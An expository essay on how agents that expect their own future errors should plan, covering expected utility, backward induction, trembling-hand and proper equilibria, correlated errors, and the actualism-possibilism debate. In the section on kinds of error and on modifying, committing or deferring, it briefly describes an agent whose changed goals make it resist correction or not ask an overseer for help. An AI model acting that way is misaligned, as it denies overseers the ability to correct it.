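# How agents that expect their own future errors should plan, commit and self-modify

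## Choosing when you expect to make mistakes later

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a company, a robot or a chess program, should pursue its goals when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. The standard theory describes an agent that reasons correctly and then does what it concludes it should. Real agents do neither reliably, and many of them know it. A driver knows that they react slowly after midnight, and someone who has given up drinking knows that they tend to drink again if they go to a bar. Such agents have to choose now while expecting that they may well choose badly later.

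Work on this problem is spread across several fields, which all start from the same few tools. Game theorists have studied players who sometimes make a move by accident, and economists and philosophers have studied people who foresee their own weakness of will. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an ideal reasoning agent would be like, have asked when a machine could rely on later versions of itself.

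### Expected utility, decision trees and policies

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the walker prefers it. Staying dry with free hands has a utility of 10, staying dry but encumbered 5, and getting wet 0. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability given that act. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since the walker stays dry but encumbered whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella.

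The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. If the three utilities are changed to 8, 4 and 2, the walker still ranks the outcomes the same way, but leaving the umbrella is now worth 4.4 and taking it is worth 4. Getting wet is now less bad relative to the other outcomes, so the risk is worth taking. Likewise, how bad a mistake is will matter as much as how often it happens.

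A decision tree is the usual way to picture a sequence of choices. Poole and Mackworth (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Lecture 9.2*, draw a square wherever the agent decides and a circle wherever the result depends on chance. Each path through the tree ends in an outcome with a utility.

A policy is a rule that says what to do in every situation the agent may meet. "Bring the umbrella only if the forecast is rainy" is a policy. Poole and Mackworth count eight such policies when there are three possible forecasts and two acts for each (*Sequential Decisions*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*). Their slightly richer example, in which an agent decides whether to check for smoke and whether to call for help, has 1,024. Every policy has an expected utility, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats. These expected utilities assume that the agent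 will follow the policy.

### What backward induction takes for granted

Two squares are enough to show the difficulty. At the first, the agent can stop and take 70, or continue. If it continues it reaches a second square, where the right act pays 100 and the wrong act pays 0. (All three numbers are utilities.)

Backward induction solves a decision tree from its last choices to its first. At the second square, 100 is better than 0, so the planner replaces that square with 100. At the first square, 100 is better than 70, so the agent should continue. Replacing the second square with 100 assumes that the agent will perform the best act there, since it receives 100 only if it does.

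Suppose instead that the agent has an error rate of e at that choice, meaning it takes the wrong act with probability e. Continuing is then worth 100(1−e) + 0·e = 100(1−e). At an error rate of 0.1, continuing is worth 90, so the agent should continue. At 0.4 it is worth 60, so the agent should stop. The two options are equally good at 0.3. More generally, if stopping is worth S, the right act G and the wrong act B, the agent should stop when e exceeds (G−S)/(G−B). If the wrong act is worth −100 instead of 0, the threshold falls from 0.3 to 0.15.

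An agent that expects to make mistakes can still use backward induction, at least on a broad reading of the term. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines it as predicting what you would choose at later points and taking those predictions into account at earlier ones. People usually predict that the agent would choose the best available act. An agent that expects to err can instead predict what it would really do. For each later choice, it averages the values of the acts it might take, weighted by how likely it is to take them. It looks for the best act only in the choice it faces now.

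Theorists often implicitly assume that an agent will choose correctly later. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, describes dynamic consistency, the condition that an agent's planned behaviour at later points must match its actual behaviour. Hammond notes that one can satisfy this condition by construction, by modelling only what the agent actually does at each point and leaving out its earlier plans. But this removes the mismatch between plan and conduct, which an error-prone agent needs to think about.

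Gustafsson shows that the assumption of future rationality can decide the first move even when the errors it rules out lie off the path a rational agent would take. In his example, an exploiter offers up to three trades to someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If this person expects to choose rationally at every later offer, backward induction leads them to accept all three trades and end up paying for the A they started with. If they instead predict certain irrational choices later, accepting the first trade would leave them with C and refusing it would leave them with B, so they should refuse. These errors would all come after a first irrational move, so Gustafsson says that ruling them out requires assuming that people still trust their own rationality just after acting irrationally. He finds it implausible that rationality requires this. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money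 pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, count it as an advantage of their new argument that it does not need the assumption.

Machine learning supplies a version with measured numbers. In reinforcement learning a program learns from reward which actions to take, and while it learns it takes some steps at random in order to explore. These random steps are deliberate as a policy, but each one acts like a slip. In *On-Policy Learning*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, Poole and Mackworth compare two learning methods. Q-learning estimates what each action is worth if every later step is the best one. SARSA estimates what it is worth given the steps the program really takes, random ones included. From one starting position the program can go up, towards a region where a random step is dangerous, or right, away from it:

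| Method | Value of going up | Value of going right | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (assumes correct later steps) | 23.28 | 19.48 | up |
| SARSA, 10% random steps | 13.95 | 13.04 | up |
| SARSA, 20% random steps | 7.90 | 9.27 | right |

This is the 70-or-continue choice again, with a threshold between 10% and 20%. The true error rate is a little lower than the share of random steps, since a random step is sometimes the best one. In a well-known example from Sutton and Barto's textbook, a program walks from start to goal beside a cliff, with one step in ten subject to random choice. It loses 1 point per step and 100 for a fall. Q-learning learns the short path along the edge and occasionally falls, while Sarsa learns the longer path away from the edge.

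The right plan depends on whether the errors will persist. Q-learning finds the best path for a program that has stopped exploring, and Poole and Mackworth recommend it when the finished agent will take no random steps.

### Different errors behind the same rate

The number e doesn't indicate why the agent makes mistakes. The cause hardly affects the choice between 70 and continuing, but it becomes very important once the agent can do something about the error, because a fix for one kind of error may be useless or harmful against another.

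The simplest kind of mistake is a slip, which game theorists call a tremble, after Reinhard Selten's "trembling hand". The agent correctly identifies the act worth 100 and intends to do it, but does the other one instead. It would agree at that moment that it had made a mistake, and would welcome a safeguard against slips.

An agent optimises poorly when it carries out its decision correctly but decided on the wrong action because it could not search far enough. Hammond's example is chess, where even the strongest programs can fully analyse only a small proportion of the possible continuations, so they stop early and estimate the value of the positions they have reached. More time or a better search reduces this kind of error. Waiting may reduce it too, because each move rules out some branches and the player can use the freed effort on the rest. A planner limited in this way has some reason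 to expect its later self to choose better than it can now, whereas the usual worry is that its later self will choose worse.

False beliefs can lead to a bad choice even if the calculation is perfect. Hammond describes an agency deciding whether to deepen a village well. It accounts for the drilling, the pump and the effect on local prices, but does not consider that the deeper well may lower the water table under neighbouring villages. Rechecking the arithmetic would not help. The agency needs a groundwater survey, but it has to suspect this before it will order one.

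An agent with wrong goals takes the act worth 0 on purpose. The standard case is Ulysses, who wants to hear the sirens and sail home, but knows that once he hears them he will want to stay. The later self doesn't think anything has gone wrong, so it may resist correction, whereas an agent that had merely slipped would welcome it. A slip might happen one time in ten, but a changed goal tends to produce the wrong act every time the occasion arises. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses how an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, and can alter itself, could be sure that improving itself would not change its original goals in undesirable ways. It also describes how a subsystem built to pursue a subgoal, such as making money, may do so at the expense of the whole agent's goals.

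Another kind of error is forgetting, where the agent has to choose without remembering something it knew or did earlier. Errors can also come from outside the agent. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, discusses a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. AIXI, a theoretical model of an agent with unlimited computing power, would handle this badly. It plans its later actions without predicting whether it will carry them out, so it would keep re-entering the room, each time planning to behave properly. Wyeth separates "noisy" situations, in which the chosen action has some fixed chance of turning into another, from "out-of-control" ones, in which what happens does not depend on the choice at all. Choosing well still helps in a noisy room, but in an out-of-control room the only useful decision is the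 earlier one about whether to go in.

These kinds of error overlap, since a flipped bit might corrupt a belief or a goal as easily as a movement. They can also share a cause, and then they are correlated, so that one error makes others more likely. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, give two reasons to expect this. Someone who finds they have just chosen irrationally has grounds to doubt their next choice, and irrational acts "might become a bad habit".

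### Why one's own error is not like the weather

In theory, an agent can treat its later error the way the walker treats rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* does this for Ulysses, using a table with one column for "later choose sirens", with probability 1, and another for "later choose Ithaca", with probability 0. Given those columns, being tied to the mast is the best option. For the two-square tree, the columns would be "err at the second choice", with probability e, and "choose correctly", with probability 1−e.

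The columns of a decision table are supposed to list things outside the chooser's control, but a later choice is not clearly outside it, because the agent who predicts the error is also the one who will make it. Some philosophers have thought this rules out the prediction altogether. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that someone deliberating about an act cannot sensibly assign a probability to doing it. One of their reasons, as Wlodek Rabinowicz reports in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002), is that a person's willingness to bet on their own choice depends on what they would gain by making the bet come true, so the odds they accept don't measure what they believe. Rabinowicz disputes the conclusion, and Hájek has examined and rejected the main arguments for it.

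The dispute is mostly about the act the agent is deciding on now, whereas the error rate e in the two-square tree applies to a later act. The agent needs e to choose well at the first square. At the second square it compares 100 with 0 and doesn't need e. Getting this choice wrong 40% of the time is no reason to pick the 0, though it may be a reason to slow down and check.

There is also a moral worry that a person who says "I'd only have made a mess of it" may be using a forecast as an excuse. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, grants that this complaint has some truth in it but holds that imperfect agents have responsibilities of self-management, which seem to require them to take account of the ways they predictably go wrong. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) starts instead from a default entitlement to rely on one's own agency, under which a person may move straight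 from reasons for doing something to the view that they will do it, "until shown wrong". The two positions are closer than they look, because a record of errors at the same sort of choice plausibly counts as being shown wrong, and an agent without such a record has little basis for estimating e.

Predicting one's own errors still differs from predicting the weather in two practical ways. First, the prediction changes what the agent does and can keep a bad pattern going. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) includes a case in which a planner keeps making the worse move because it does not "trust its future self" to follow up the better one. Second, an agent estimates e with the same faculties that produce its errors, so whatever distorts the later choice may already be distorting the estimate.

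### Modify, commit or defer

An agent may be able to lower its error rate e, but in the two-square tree this is worth at most 30. With no errors, continuing is worth 100. Otherwise the agent can take 70 by stopping or expect 100(1−e) by continuing, whichever is better. Eliminating errors is therefore worth 100e when e is below 0.3, and 30 at any higher rate because the agent can always stop. It is worth the same to an agent that errs nine times in ten as to one that errs four times in ten.

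An agent that expects to make mistakes later might try to prevent them by changing its own future policy, beliefs or goals. Whether it should accept the power to do so depends on what it would change, how likely it is to get the change wrong, and whether it could undo the result. An agent with false beliefs would rely on those beliefs when deciding how to change itself.

An agent that expects to make mistakes later might commit in advance by removing or penalising the options it expects to misuse. Anyone proposing this has to specify which options these are, what happens in situations nobody foresaw, and whether the agent can already tell which act will be right. Ulysses could tell, since he knew before sailing that he wanted to get home, but a chess player who commits on move 5 to a particular move 20 probably could not.

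The agent might instead defer, letting another party make, approve or veto the decision. To evaluate this option, it needs the overseer's error rate as well as its own, and some idea of whether the two make mistakes on the same occasions. It also matters who starts the handover, because if the agent must ask for help at the second square, an agent whose goals have changed may not ask.

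## The trembling hand and a player's own later slips

A plan for a game has to give a move for every point in the game tree, including points that correct play would never reach. Those moves matter because players often stay on one path only to avoid what would happen on another. But it is hard to say what a rational player should expect at a point that only a mistake can lead to. In *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (1975), the economist Reinhard Selten dealt with this by assuming that players make mistakes, at rates that shrink towards zero. Theorists who took up the idea had to decide whether players should plan for their own slips or only for other players'.

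### Moves that correct play never reaches

In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. *Strategic equilibrium* (Eric van Damme, 2002) uses a small game to show why this is not enough. The game can be read as a story about market entry. A newcomer can stay out of a market, which pays it 1 and the established firm 3. If the newcomer enters, the established firm can fight, which leaves both with 0, or give way, which pays the newcomer 3 and the established firm 1.

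The game has a Nash equilibrium in which the newcomer stays out and the firm would fight an entrant. Staying out is the best reply to a firm that would fight, and planning to fight doesn't reduce the firm's payoff as long as nobody enters. But if the newcomer did enter, the firm would lose 1 by fighting, so the newcomer has no reason to believe the threat. In 1965 Selten proposed excluding such equilibria by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game tree that is a complete game in itself.

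By 1975 he had found cases that this test misses. Hillas and Kohlberg reproduce one with three players. The first player chooses T or B. After B, the second player chooses R, which ends the game with 1 for everyone, or L. After T, or after B and L, the third player chooses U or D without knowing which route the game took. Those two decision points form an information set, a group of points that a player cannot tell apart when at one of them. The payoffs to the first, second and third player are:

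| Route to the third player | Third player chooses U | Third player chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| T | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 2 |
| B, then L | 0, 0, 1 | 4, 4, 0 |

The strategies T, R and D form a Nash equilibrium in which the second player never moves. If the second player did move, R would give a payoff of 1 and L a payoff of 4, so R is a bad plan. The subgame test cannot detect this because the part of the tree that starts with the second player is not a complete game. The third player's information set lies half inside that part and half outside it.

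### Building in the slips

Selten's solution was to give every point in the game some chance of being reached. *Refinements of Nash equilibrium* (van Damme, 1991) quotes him as saying that this approach "looks at complete rationality as a limiting case of incomplete rationality".

The construction starts with a perturbed game, a copy of the original in which players have lapses. At each information set the player has some small probability ε of a lapse, which Selten called "momentary insanity". During a lapse, an unspecified psychological mechanism picks the act, and it picks each available act c with some positive probability σ(c). The probability that the player takes act c is therefore

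(1 − ε) × (the probability with which the player intends c) + ε × σ(c).

So every act c has a minimum probability of ε × σ(c), however strongly the player wants to avoid it. If ε is 0.02 and a lapse is equally likely to produce either of two acts, the player takes the intended act 99% of the time, since half the lapses also produce it.

Players in the perturbed game know all these probabilities. In an equilibrium of that game, each intended act is the best available, given what everyone will actually do, including their lapses. An equilibrium of the original game is perfect, or "trembling-hand perfect", if equilibria of the perturbed games approach it as the lapse probabilities shrink to zero. Selten proved that every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium, provided that the players never forget what they knew or did.

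In the three-player game, the first player sometimes slips from T to B, so the second player sometimes has to move. The second player then gets close to 4 from L and 1 from R, so a sensible second player intends L. The equilibrium with T, R and D therefore fails the test. The equilibrium with B, R and U passes. It gives every player a payoff of 1, and the third player moves only after a slip. U is the third player's better choice if the second player slips to L a little more than twice as often as the first player slips to T.

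The test is permissive because an equilibrium counts as perfect if some pattern of vanishing slips supports it, even if no real player errs in that pattern. An agent with a record of its own errors could rule out many of the patterns the definition allows.

Selten also made errors at different points independent, so one slip does not make another more likely. He did this with what he called the agent normal form, in which a separate agent controls each of a player's information sets. A player's agents all have the same payoffs, but none can control what another does. Van Damme describes the result as a team of identically motivated agents. Each agent counts on the others to try their best but allows for their slips.

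### Whose slips to plan for

A one-player game shows what the agent normal form implies. The player can choose Out, which gives a payoff of 1, or In, which leads to a second choice between 1 and 0. Without slips, both moves lead to 1. If the player errs at the second choice with probability e, In is worth 1 − e, so Out is strictly better for any e above zero. Out is therefore the only perfect first move, even though its advantage disappears as e approaches zero.

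Selten's version, extensive-form perfection, requires players to allow for their own later slips in this way. Van Damme dropped that requirement in *A relation between perfect equilibria in extensive form games and proper equilibria* (1984). In his quasi-perfect equilibrium, players allow for slips by others but assume they will carry out the rest of their own plan correctly, even if they have already slipped. The one-player game has no other players, so In is as good as Out. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, find this odd and ask why, if mistakes are possible at all, the player would risk one when the best payoff is available immediately.

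Normal-form perfection also ignores a player's own later slips, but it treats other players' slips differently. The normal form of a game is a table in which each player picks a whole plan at the start, so a slip replaces the entire plan with another one. This concept too accepts both In and Out in the one-player game.

| Type of perfection | Slips that a player allows for | Acceptable first moves |
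|---|---|---|
| Extensive-form | Everyone's, including the player's own later ones | Out |
| Quasi-perfect | Other players' slips in single moves | In or Out |
| Normal-form | Other players' slips into whole wrong plans | In or Out |

Another of van Damme's games, this time with two players, shows the difference between slipping in a move and slipping into a plan. The first player can end the game, giving each player 2, or continue. If the game continues, the first player chooses t or b while the second simultaneously chooses l or r. The first player gets 3 or 1 from t, depending on the second player's choice, and 0 from b. The second player gets 1 from l, whereas r gives 0 against t and, in one version of the game, 2 against b.

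Since t is always better than b, the second player should expect t and choose l, and the first player should continue and collect 3. Yet normal-form perfection also allows an equilibrium in which the first player ends the game and the second player plans r. Planning r is better if b follows more than half of the first player's accidental continuations, so the second player only has to believe that a first player who continues by accident has usually slipped into the whole plan "continue, then b". This belief is impossible with Selten's independent agents, because the agent who chooses between t and b is not the one who slipped.

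In the one-player game, the choice between these definitions matters only because In and Out are tied. Suppose the good result at the second choice is worth 1.01 instead of 1. In is then worth 1.01(1 − e), which exceeds 1 whenever e is below about 0.99%. As e shrinks to zero, it falls below that figure, so In is the right choice under all three definitions. But an agent that really errs 5% of the time gets 1.01 × 0.95 = 0.9595 from In and should choose Out.

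Blume and Meier note that extensive-form perfection and quasi-perfection select the same equilibria except for special combinations of payoffs. Slips whose probability shrinks to zero mostly break ties, and they don't determine how large an advantage must be to justify a real risk of error.

### Mertens' voting game

In *Two examples of strategic equilibrium*, Mertens (1995) makes the strongest case against planning for one's own slips. In his game, two players who want the same thing vote on which of them should make a decision. If both vote for the same player, that player decides. If each votes for the other, the good decision is made automatically. If each votes for themselves, a coin toss picks who decides, and that player isn't told whether the coin or the other player's vote chose them.

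Hillas and Kohlberg suggest payoffs of 10 to each player for the good decision. After a bad one, the player who made it gets 0 and the other gets 1, since it feels slightly worse to have been responsible. Call the players A and B, and suppose that A would decide wrongly with probability p and B with probability q. A's expected payoffs are then:

| | B votes for B | B votes for A |
|---|---|---|
| A votes for A | 10 − 5p − 4.5q | 10 − 10p |
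| A votes for B | 10 − 9q | 10 |

If B votes for B, A does better by also voting for B whenever p is more than 0.9q. If B votes for A, A does better by voting for B whenever p is above zero. So if A is at least as likely to slip as B, A should vote for B regardless of B's vote, and the same reasoning applies to B. One of them must be at least as likely to slip as the other, and Selten's definition gives everyone the same correct view of the slip rates, so at least one player always votes for the other. This remains true however small p and q become.

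Mertens considers this a defect. Suppose A will not slip, so p is zero. Depending on B's vote, voting for A and then deciding correctly is now worth 10 − 4.5q or 10, while voting for B is worth 10 − 9q or 10. Voting for A is never worse and sometimes better, so it weakly dominates voting for B. Each player's dominant strategy is therefore to vote for themselves and decide correctly. Both players do this in quasi-perfect equilibrium, but extensive-form perfection rejects the equilibrium in which they do. Mertens, in a passage that Blume and Meier quote, called the quasi-perfect concept "far superior to the original unqualified perfection itself".

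The argument works if slips are only a technical device. Hillas and Kohlberg say a tremble might represent either a real mistake, of the sort no player can ever rule out, or a player's slight uncertainty about what other people will do. Quasi-perfection suits the second reading, under which it makes little sense for players to be uncertain about their own plans.

If the slips are real, however, Mertens' dominant strategy requires the player to decide correctly, which the player cannot guarantee. Suppose both players err 5% of the time. If each votes for themselves, each expects 10 − 9.5 × 0.05 = 9.525. If each votes for the other, they get the good decision automatically and each receives 10, so the supposedly defective behaviour is better for both. If both vote for themselves because each thinks the other is clearly more likely to slip, at least one of them is wrong.

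A milder form of the worry remains in a game of van Damme's, where a player can make a simple choice or hand it to someone else. Either way, the player receives 1 if the choice is right and 0 if it is wrong. Extensive-form perfection permits the player to hand it over because, under some pattern of slips, the other person is less likely to err. The definition doesn't establish whether that pattern is the true one. The player needs to compare the two actual error rates, and should keep the choice if their own is lower.

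Blume and Meier propose a compromise in which players allow for their own later slips but treat them as infinitely less likely than everyone else's combined. They take the probability that each player assigns to their own slips to zero first, and then the probability of others' slips. Their player picks Out in the one-player game and keeps the simple choice in van Damme's game. This is a neat rule for breaking ties, and it never selects a weakly dominated strategy. But it fixes in advance how likely an agent's own slips are compared with others', and an agent with a poor record needs to make that comparison itself. In the voting game, the rule still has both players vote for themselves.

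### When costly mistakes are rarer

In Selten's model, the chance of a slip need not depend on the stakes, so a player might be as likely to slip into ruin as into a trivial loss, or more so. Roger Myerson argued in 1978 that players try harder to avoid worse mistakes and so make them less often. His proper equilibrium builds in this assumption. If one strategy gives a player a lower expected payoff than another, given what everyone else is doing, the player must use it at most ε times as often as the better one, where ε is a small positive number. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such play as ε shrinks to zero.

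This rules out the strange equilibrium in which the first player ends the game with 2 for each and the second plans r. Given r, the first player gets 1 from slipping into "continue, then t" and 0 from slipping into "continue, then b". The slip involving b loses more, so it must be far rarer, and the second player should expect t and choose l. Milgrom and Mollner's *Extended proper equilibrium* applies the idea across players as well, so that everyone regards any slip that doesn't lower the payoff of the player who makes it as more likely than any slip that does, even if different players make them.

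Proper equilibrium helps less with a player's own slips. Van Damme reports that every proper equilibrium leads to a quasi-perfect outcome in any game tree with the same normal form, so here too players expect to carry out their own plans without error. *Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017) also objects that Myerson's definition assumes severe mistakes are much rarer than mild ones without explaining why.

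In quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey developed in the 1990s, players still make errors, but they make them less often when the errors would lose them more payoff. In the usual version, the probability of an act with expected payoff u is proportional to exp(λu), where λ measures how precisely the player responds to payoffs. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the player approaches perfect play. In the version for game trees, players moving early take account of how they and others will actually choose later, including the errors.

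In the one-player game where the second choice yields 1.01 or 0, a λ of about 2.9 gives an error rate of 5% at that choice, so In is again worth 0.9595. If the wrong act yields −1 instead of 0 and the error rate stays at 5%, the value of In falls to 0.9095. In the quantal response model, however, the larger gap between the acts reduces the error rate to about 0.28%, so the harsher penalty raises the value of In to about 1.004, which is better than Out.

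Which of these answers is right depends on the cause of the errors. Quantal response is plausible for someone who pays more attention when more is at stake, but it would poorly predict the errors of someone whose hand shakes more under pressure. It would also mislead an agent whose goals will change, because the later self will respond to its own view of the stakes and may choose the wrong act more reliably when more depends on it.

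The model also predicts errors at the first choice. With the original payoffs, Out is better by only 0.0405, and a player with the same λ chooses it 53% of the time. Someone who is careless about small differences will often fail to take a precaution that is only slightly worthwhile.

### Real error rates and long plans

The longer the plan, the more the zero-error limit understates the risk of failure. If a plan needs 20 correct choices in a row, the chance of completing it approaches 1 as the error rate shrinks to zero. At a fixed error rate of 5% per choice, with independent errors, the chance is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%.

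Small doubts about other players' reasoning can accumulate too. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to pass or end the game, and the total payoff grows with each pass. Whoever ends the game does slightly better than if they had passed and the other player had ended it on the next turn. Backward induction therefore predicts that the first player will end it immediately. *Backward induction with players who doubt others' faultlessness* assumes that players see a small chance that others will reach a different conclusion from the same analysis. Under that assumption, the prediction that players will not cooperate fails if the game is long enough.

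Theorists who defend the limit can reply that Selten used slips to define what is rational at points that players reach only by error, not to measure errors, so the slips should be as small as possible. This is a fair defence of the definition. It also means that calling an equilibrium "perfect" doesn't show that it suits an agent whose errors are large enough to affect its payoffs.

### Errors with a common cause

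Van Damme reports a different objection, raised by Ken Binmore in 1987, that in some settings it is more natural for a player's mistakes to be correlated. A systematic fault in how someone thinks is likely to show up more than once. Clausing gives the example of a chess player who has found a combination that forces checkmate in nine moves, but who may fear a mistake in the reasoning. Such a mistake could affect every later move that relies on the same analysis. *Uncertainty Aversion and Equilibrium in extensive games* grants that attributing irrational moves to trembles is logically consistent, but questions whether it is empirically plausible.

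The difference can be large in practice. Suppose an agent normally errs 1% of the time, but has a 5% chance of being impaired throughout the task and erring half the time. Before it starts, its chance of error at each choice is 3.45%. If it then notices that it has made an error, Bayes' rule raises the chance that it is impaired from 5% to about 72%, and the chance of an error at the next choice to about 36.5%. If errors were independent, the chance of an error at the next choice would still be 3.45%. In the earlier choice between taking 70 and continuing towards 100 or 0, stopping was better once the chance of error exceeded 30%, so a single slip would be enough to make the agent stop.

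Correlation between errors can help an agent complete a long plan. If a 5% error rate means that the agent has one bad day in 20 and gets everything wrong on it, the agent completes the 20-step plan 95% of the time, compared with 36% if its errors are independent. But the same correlation makes a second try useless as a safeguard. When one correct choice out of two is enough, the agent fails 0.25% of the time if its errors are independent and 5% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. An agent should therefore find out whether its errors cluster before it puts effort into double-checking.

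In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, Binmore makes a related point about other players. A rational player stays on the right path because of what they estimate would happen if they left it. But leaving it would be irrational, and other players would be foolish to ignore that evidence of irrationality when they respond. Under Selten's assumption that slips are independent, they should ignore it, because a slip at one point carries no information about the next.

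Defenders of independence can argue that without it, too few equilibria are ruled out. Van Damme describes results by Drew Fudenberg, David Kreps and David Levine for games in which players have slight doubts about each other's payoffs, so that one surprising move can change what everyone expects later. If these doubts can be chosen freely enough, any Nash equilibrium without randomisation becomes defensible again, including those that rest on empty threats. In the entry game, suppose there is a tiny chance that a fight would give both firms a payoff of 2, and that only the newcomer knows whether it would. The established firm might take entry as a sign that the payoff is 2, and fight. A newcomer who knows it is not would then be right to stay out. Van Damme doubts that such changes should count as slight, since a possibility that was almost negligible at the start determines what everyone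 does after the surprising move.

An agent that wants advice about its own errors does better to put them into the decision tree. Elon Kohlberg and Mertens held that a properly specified game already includes any probabilities of error. Hillas and Kohlberg defend the same approach against Robert Aumann, who held that true rationality requires some "noise". They argue that a theory of games without mistakes is more general, because a modeller can always apply it to a game that lists the error probabilities. The tree can include correlated errors as easily as independent ones. For the agent that may be impaired, the tree would start with a chance event that determines whether it is, and the agent's error rate at every later choice would depend on the result.

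This removes the need to assume that slips are vanishingly rare, but the modeller must supply the probabilities and decide which errors share a cause. Binmore's complaint about the whole literature on backward induction applies here. He says that the mathematics is seldom in doubt and that the real question is nearly always whether the theorist has analysed the right model.

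## Planning on what you will do or on what you could do

An agent may know that it could carry out a good plan but probably won't. Including its likely errors in the decision tree doesn't settle whether it ought to start the plan anyway. Moral philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, and computer scientists and economists have worked out how agents fare when they plan on what they will do or on what they could do.

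### Professor Procrastinate

The best-known example comes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book and is the best person to do it. Ideally, the professor would accept and write the review. But if the professor accepted, they would keep putting the work off and never write it. Declining would be better than that, because someone else could then do the review. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the example to a 1978 paper by Holly Smith, in which a student's job prospects depend on the professor's comments.

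Nothing stops the professor from writing. In cases of this kind, according to PhilPapers' *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, the agent could do something well, badly or not at all. Doing it well would be best and doing it badly worst, but the agent would in fact do it badly. This is the earlier choice between stopping and continuing, with an error rate of 1. Suppose accepting and writing is worth 100, declining 70, and accepting without writing 0.

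Actualists think that the professor should decline. They argue:

1. The value of an act is the value of what would happen if the agent did it, including what the agent would do afterwards.
2. If the professor accepted, no review would follow, so accepting is worth 0. Declining is worth 70.
3. An agent ought to do whichever available act has the highest value.
4. So the professor ought to decline.

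Possibilists think that the professor should accept. They argue:

1. An agent ought to follow the best course of action that it can carry out over the rest of its life.
2. The professor can accept and write the review, and this is the best course, worth 100.
3. An agent that ought to do two things ought to do each of them.
4. So the professor ought to accept.

The two sides can agree on every fact about the professor, including what the professor is able to do, and still disagree about whether the professor should take a predictable failure into account when answering the invitation.

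The main objection to possibilism is that it can recommend disaster. Suppose that accepting without writing the review is worth −1,000,000 instead of 0. The possibilist's argument doesn't depend on that value, so it still implies that the professor ought to accept. Possibilists such as Patricia Greenspan and Michael Zimmerman reply that the professor unconditionally ought to accept and write, but ought to decline given that no review will follow. This makes possibilism easier to believe, but it concedes most of the practical dispute, because an agent that knows it will fail meets the condition and needs the conditional obligation to choose its first move.

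Critics also point out that a friend who knew the professor well would advise declining. The possibilist Fred Feldman accepts this, but says that the best advice to give is sometimes false. If a child always does the opposite of what we say, and lives depend on the child turning right, we should not tell the child to turn right, even though that is what the child ought to do. This reply explains a friend's advice, but an agent deciding alone has no adviser who could usefully mislead it.

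Christopher Woodard raises the same problem for prudence rather than morality. It would be best for a nervous flyer to buy a plane ticket and board the plane, and they could do both, but if they bought the ticket they would stay at home. Woodard finds it hard to believe that the fact that they would stay at home is irrelevant to whether they should buy the ticket. Zimmerman holds that it is irrelevant, because boarding the plane is within the flyer's control.

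Actualism has the opposite problem of seeming to excuse vice. The professor escapes a duty to help just by being unreliable. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could easily kill nobody on either day. Actualists have to say that he ought to kill one today. They can add that he is to blame for being someone who would otherwise kill ten, but many people will still find the conclusion unacceptable.

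Possibilism can be too lenient as well. Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson describe Apathetic Andy, who can spend tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer. If he reads Singer, he will give his spare money to charity tomorrow. If he plays, he will spend the money on more games. But he *could* play tonight and still give tomorrow, which is as good as anything else he could do, so possibilism permits him to play. This is a serious flaw for an agent with a known tendency to err, because the theory gives the agent no reason to address that tendency.

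### Which failures to hold fixed

Jackson and Pargetter were actualists, but they applied actualism to whole courses of action as well as to single acts. On their view, the professor ought to decline if the choice is between accepting and declining, but ought to accept and write if the choice is among complete courses of action. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) explains that they thought the right set of options depends on which question someone is asking.

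The professor can't both decline and write the review, so the two obligations seem to contradict each other. Jackson and Pargetter's answer, as given in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), is that if the professor did accept and write, it would no longer be true that accepting leads to no review, and the obligation to decline would disappear. The professor can therefore do everything they ought to do. This answer requires Jackson and Pargetter to reject the third possibilist premise, since on their view the professor ought to accept and write but ought not to accept. Their theory also gives little help to a professor who has to answer the invitation today and wants to know which obligation comes first.

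Smith changed her own actualist theory after considering errors that happen at the same moment. A driver is behind a slow truck in a tunnel. Staying in lane at the same speed would be best, but the driver is about to change lanes without accelerating. Given the lane change, accelerating would disrupt traffic less, and staying in lane would be better given that the driver isn't accelerating. But a driver who did both would hit the truck. Smith concluded that agents should not treat what they are doing right now as fixed, because they can still change all of it.

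Securitism, which Douglas Portmore developed from this idea, says that an agent should treat a later failure as fixed only if no intention it could form now would prevent it. A course of action is securable if the agent could form an intention now that would lead it to carry out the course, and the agent ought to begin the best securable course. Portmore adds that the agent must be able to secure the course without having irrational attitudes. If someone could make sure of eating a healthy dinner only by persuading themselves that pizza would kill them, the healthy dinner would not count as securable.

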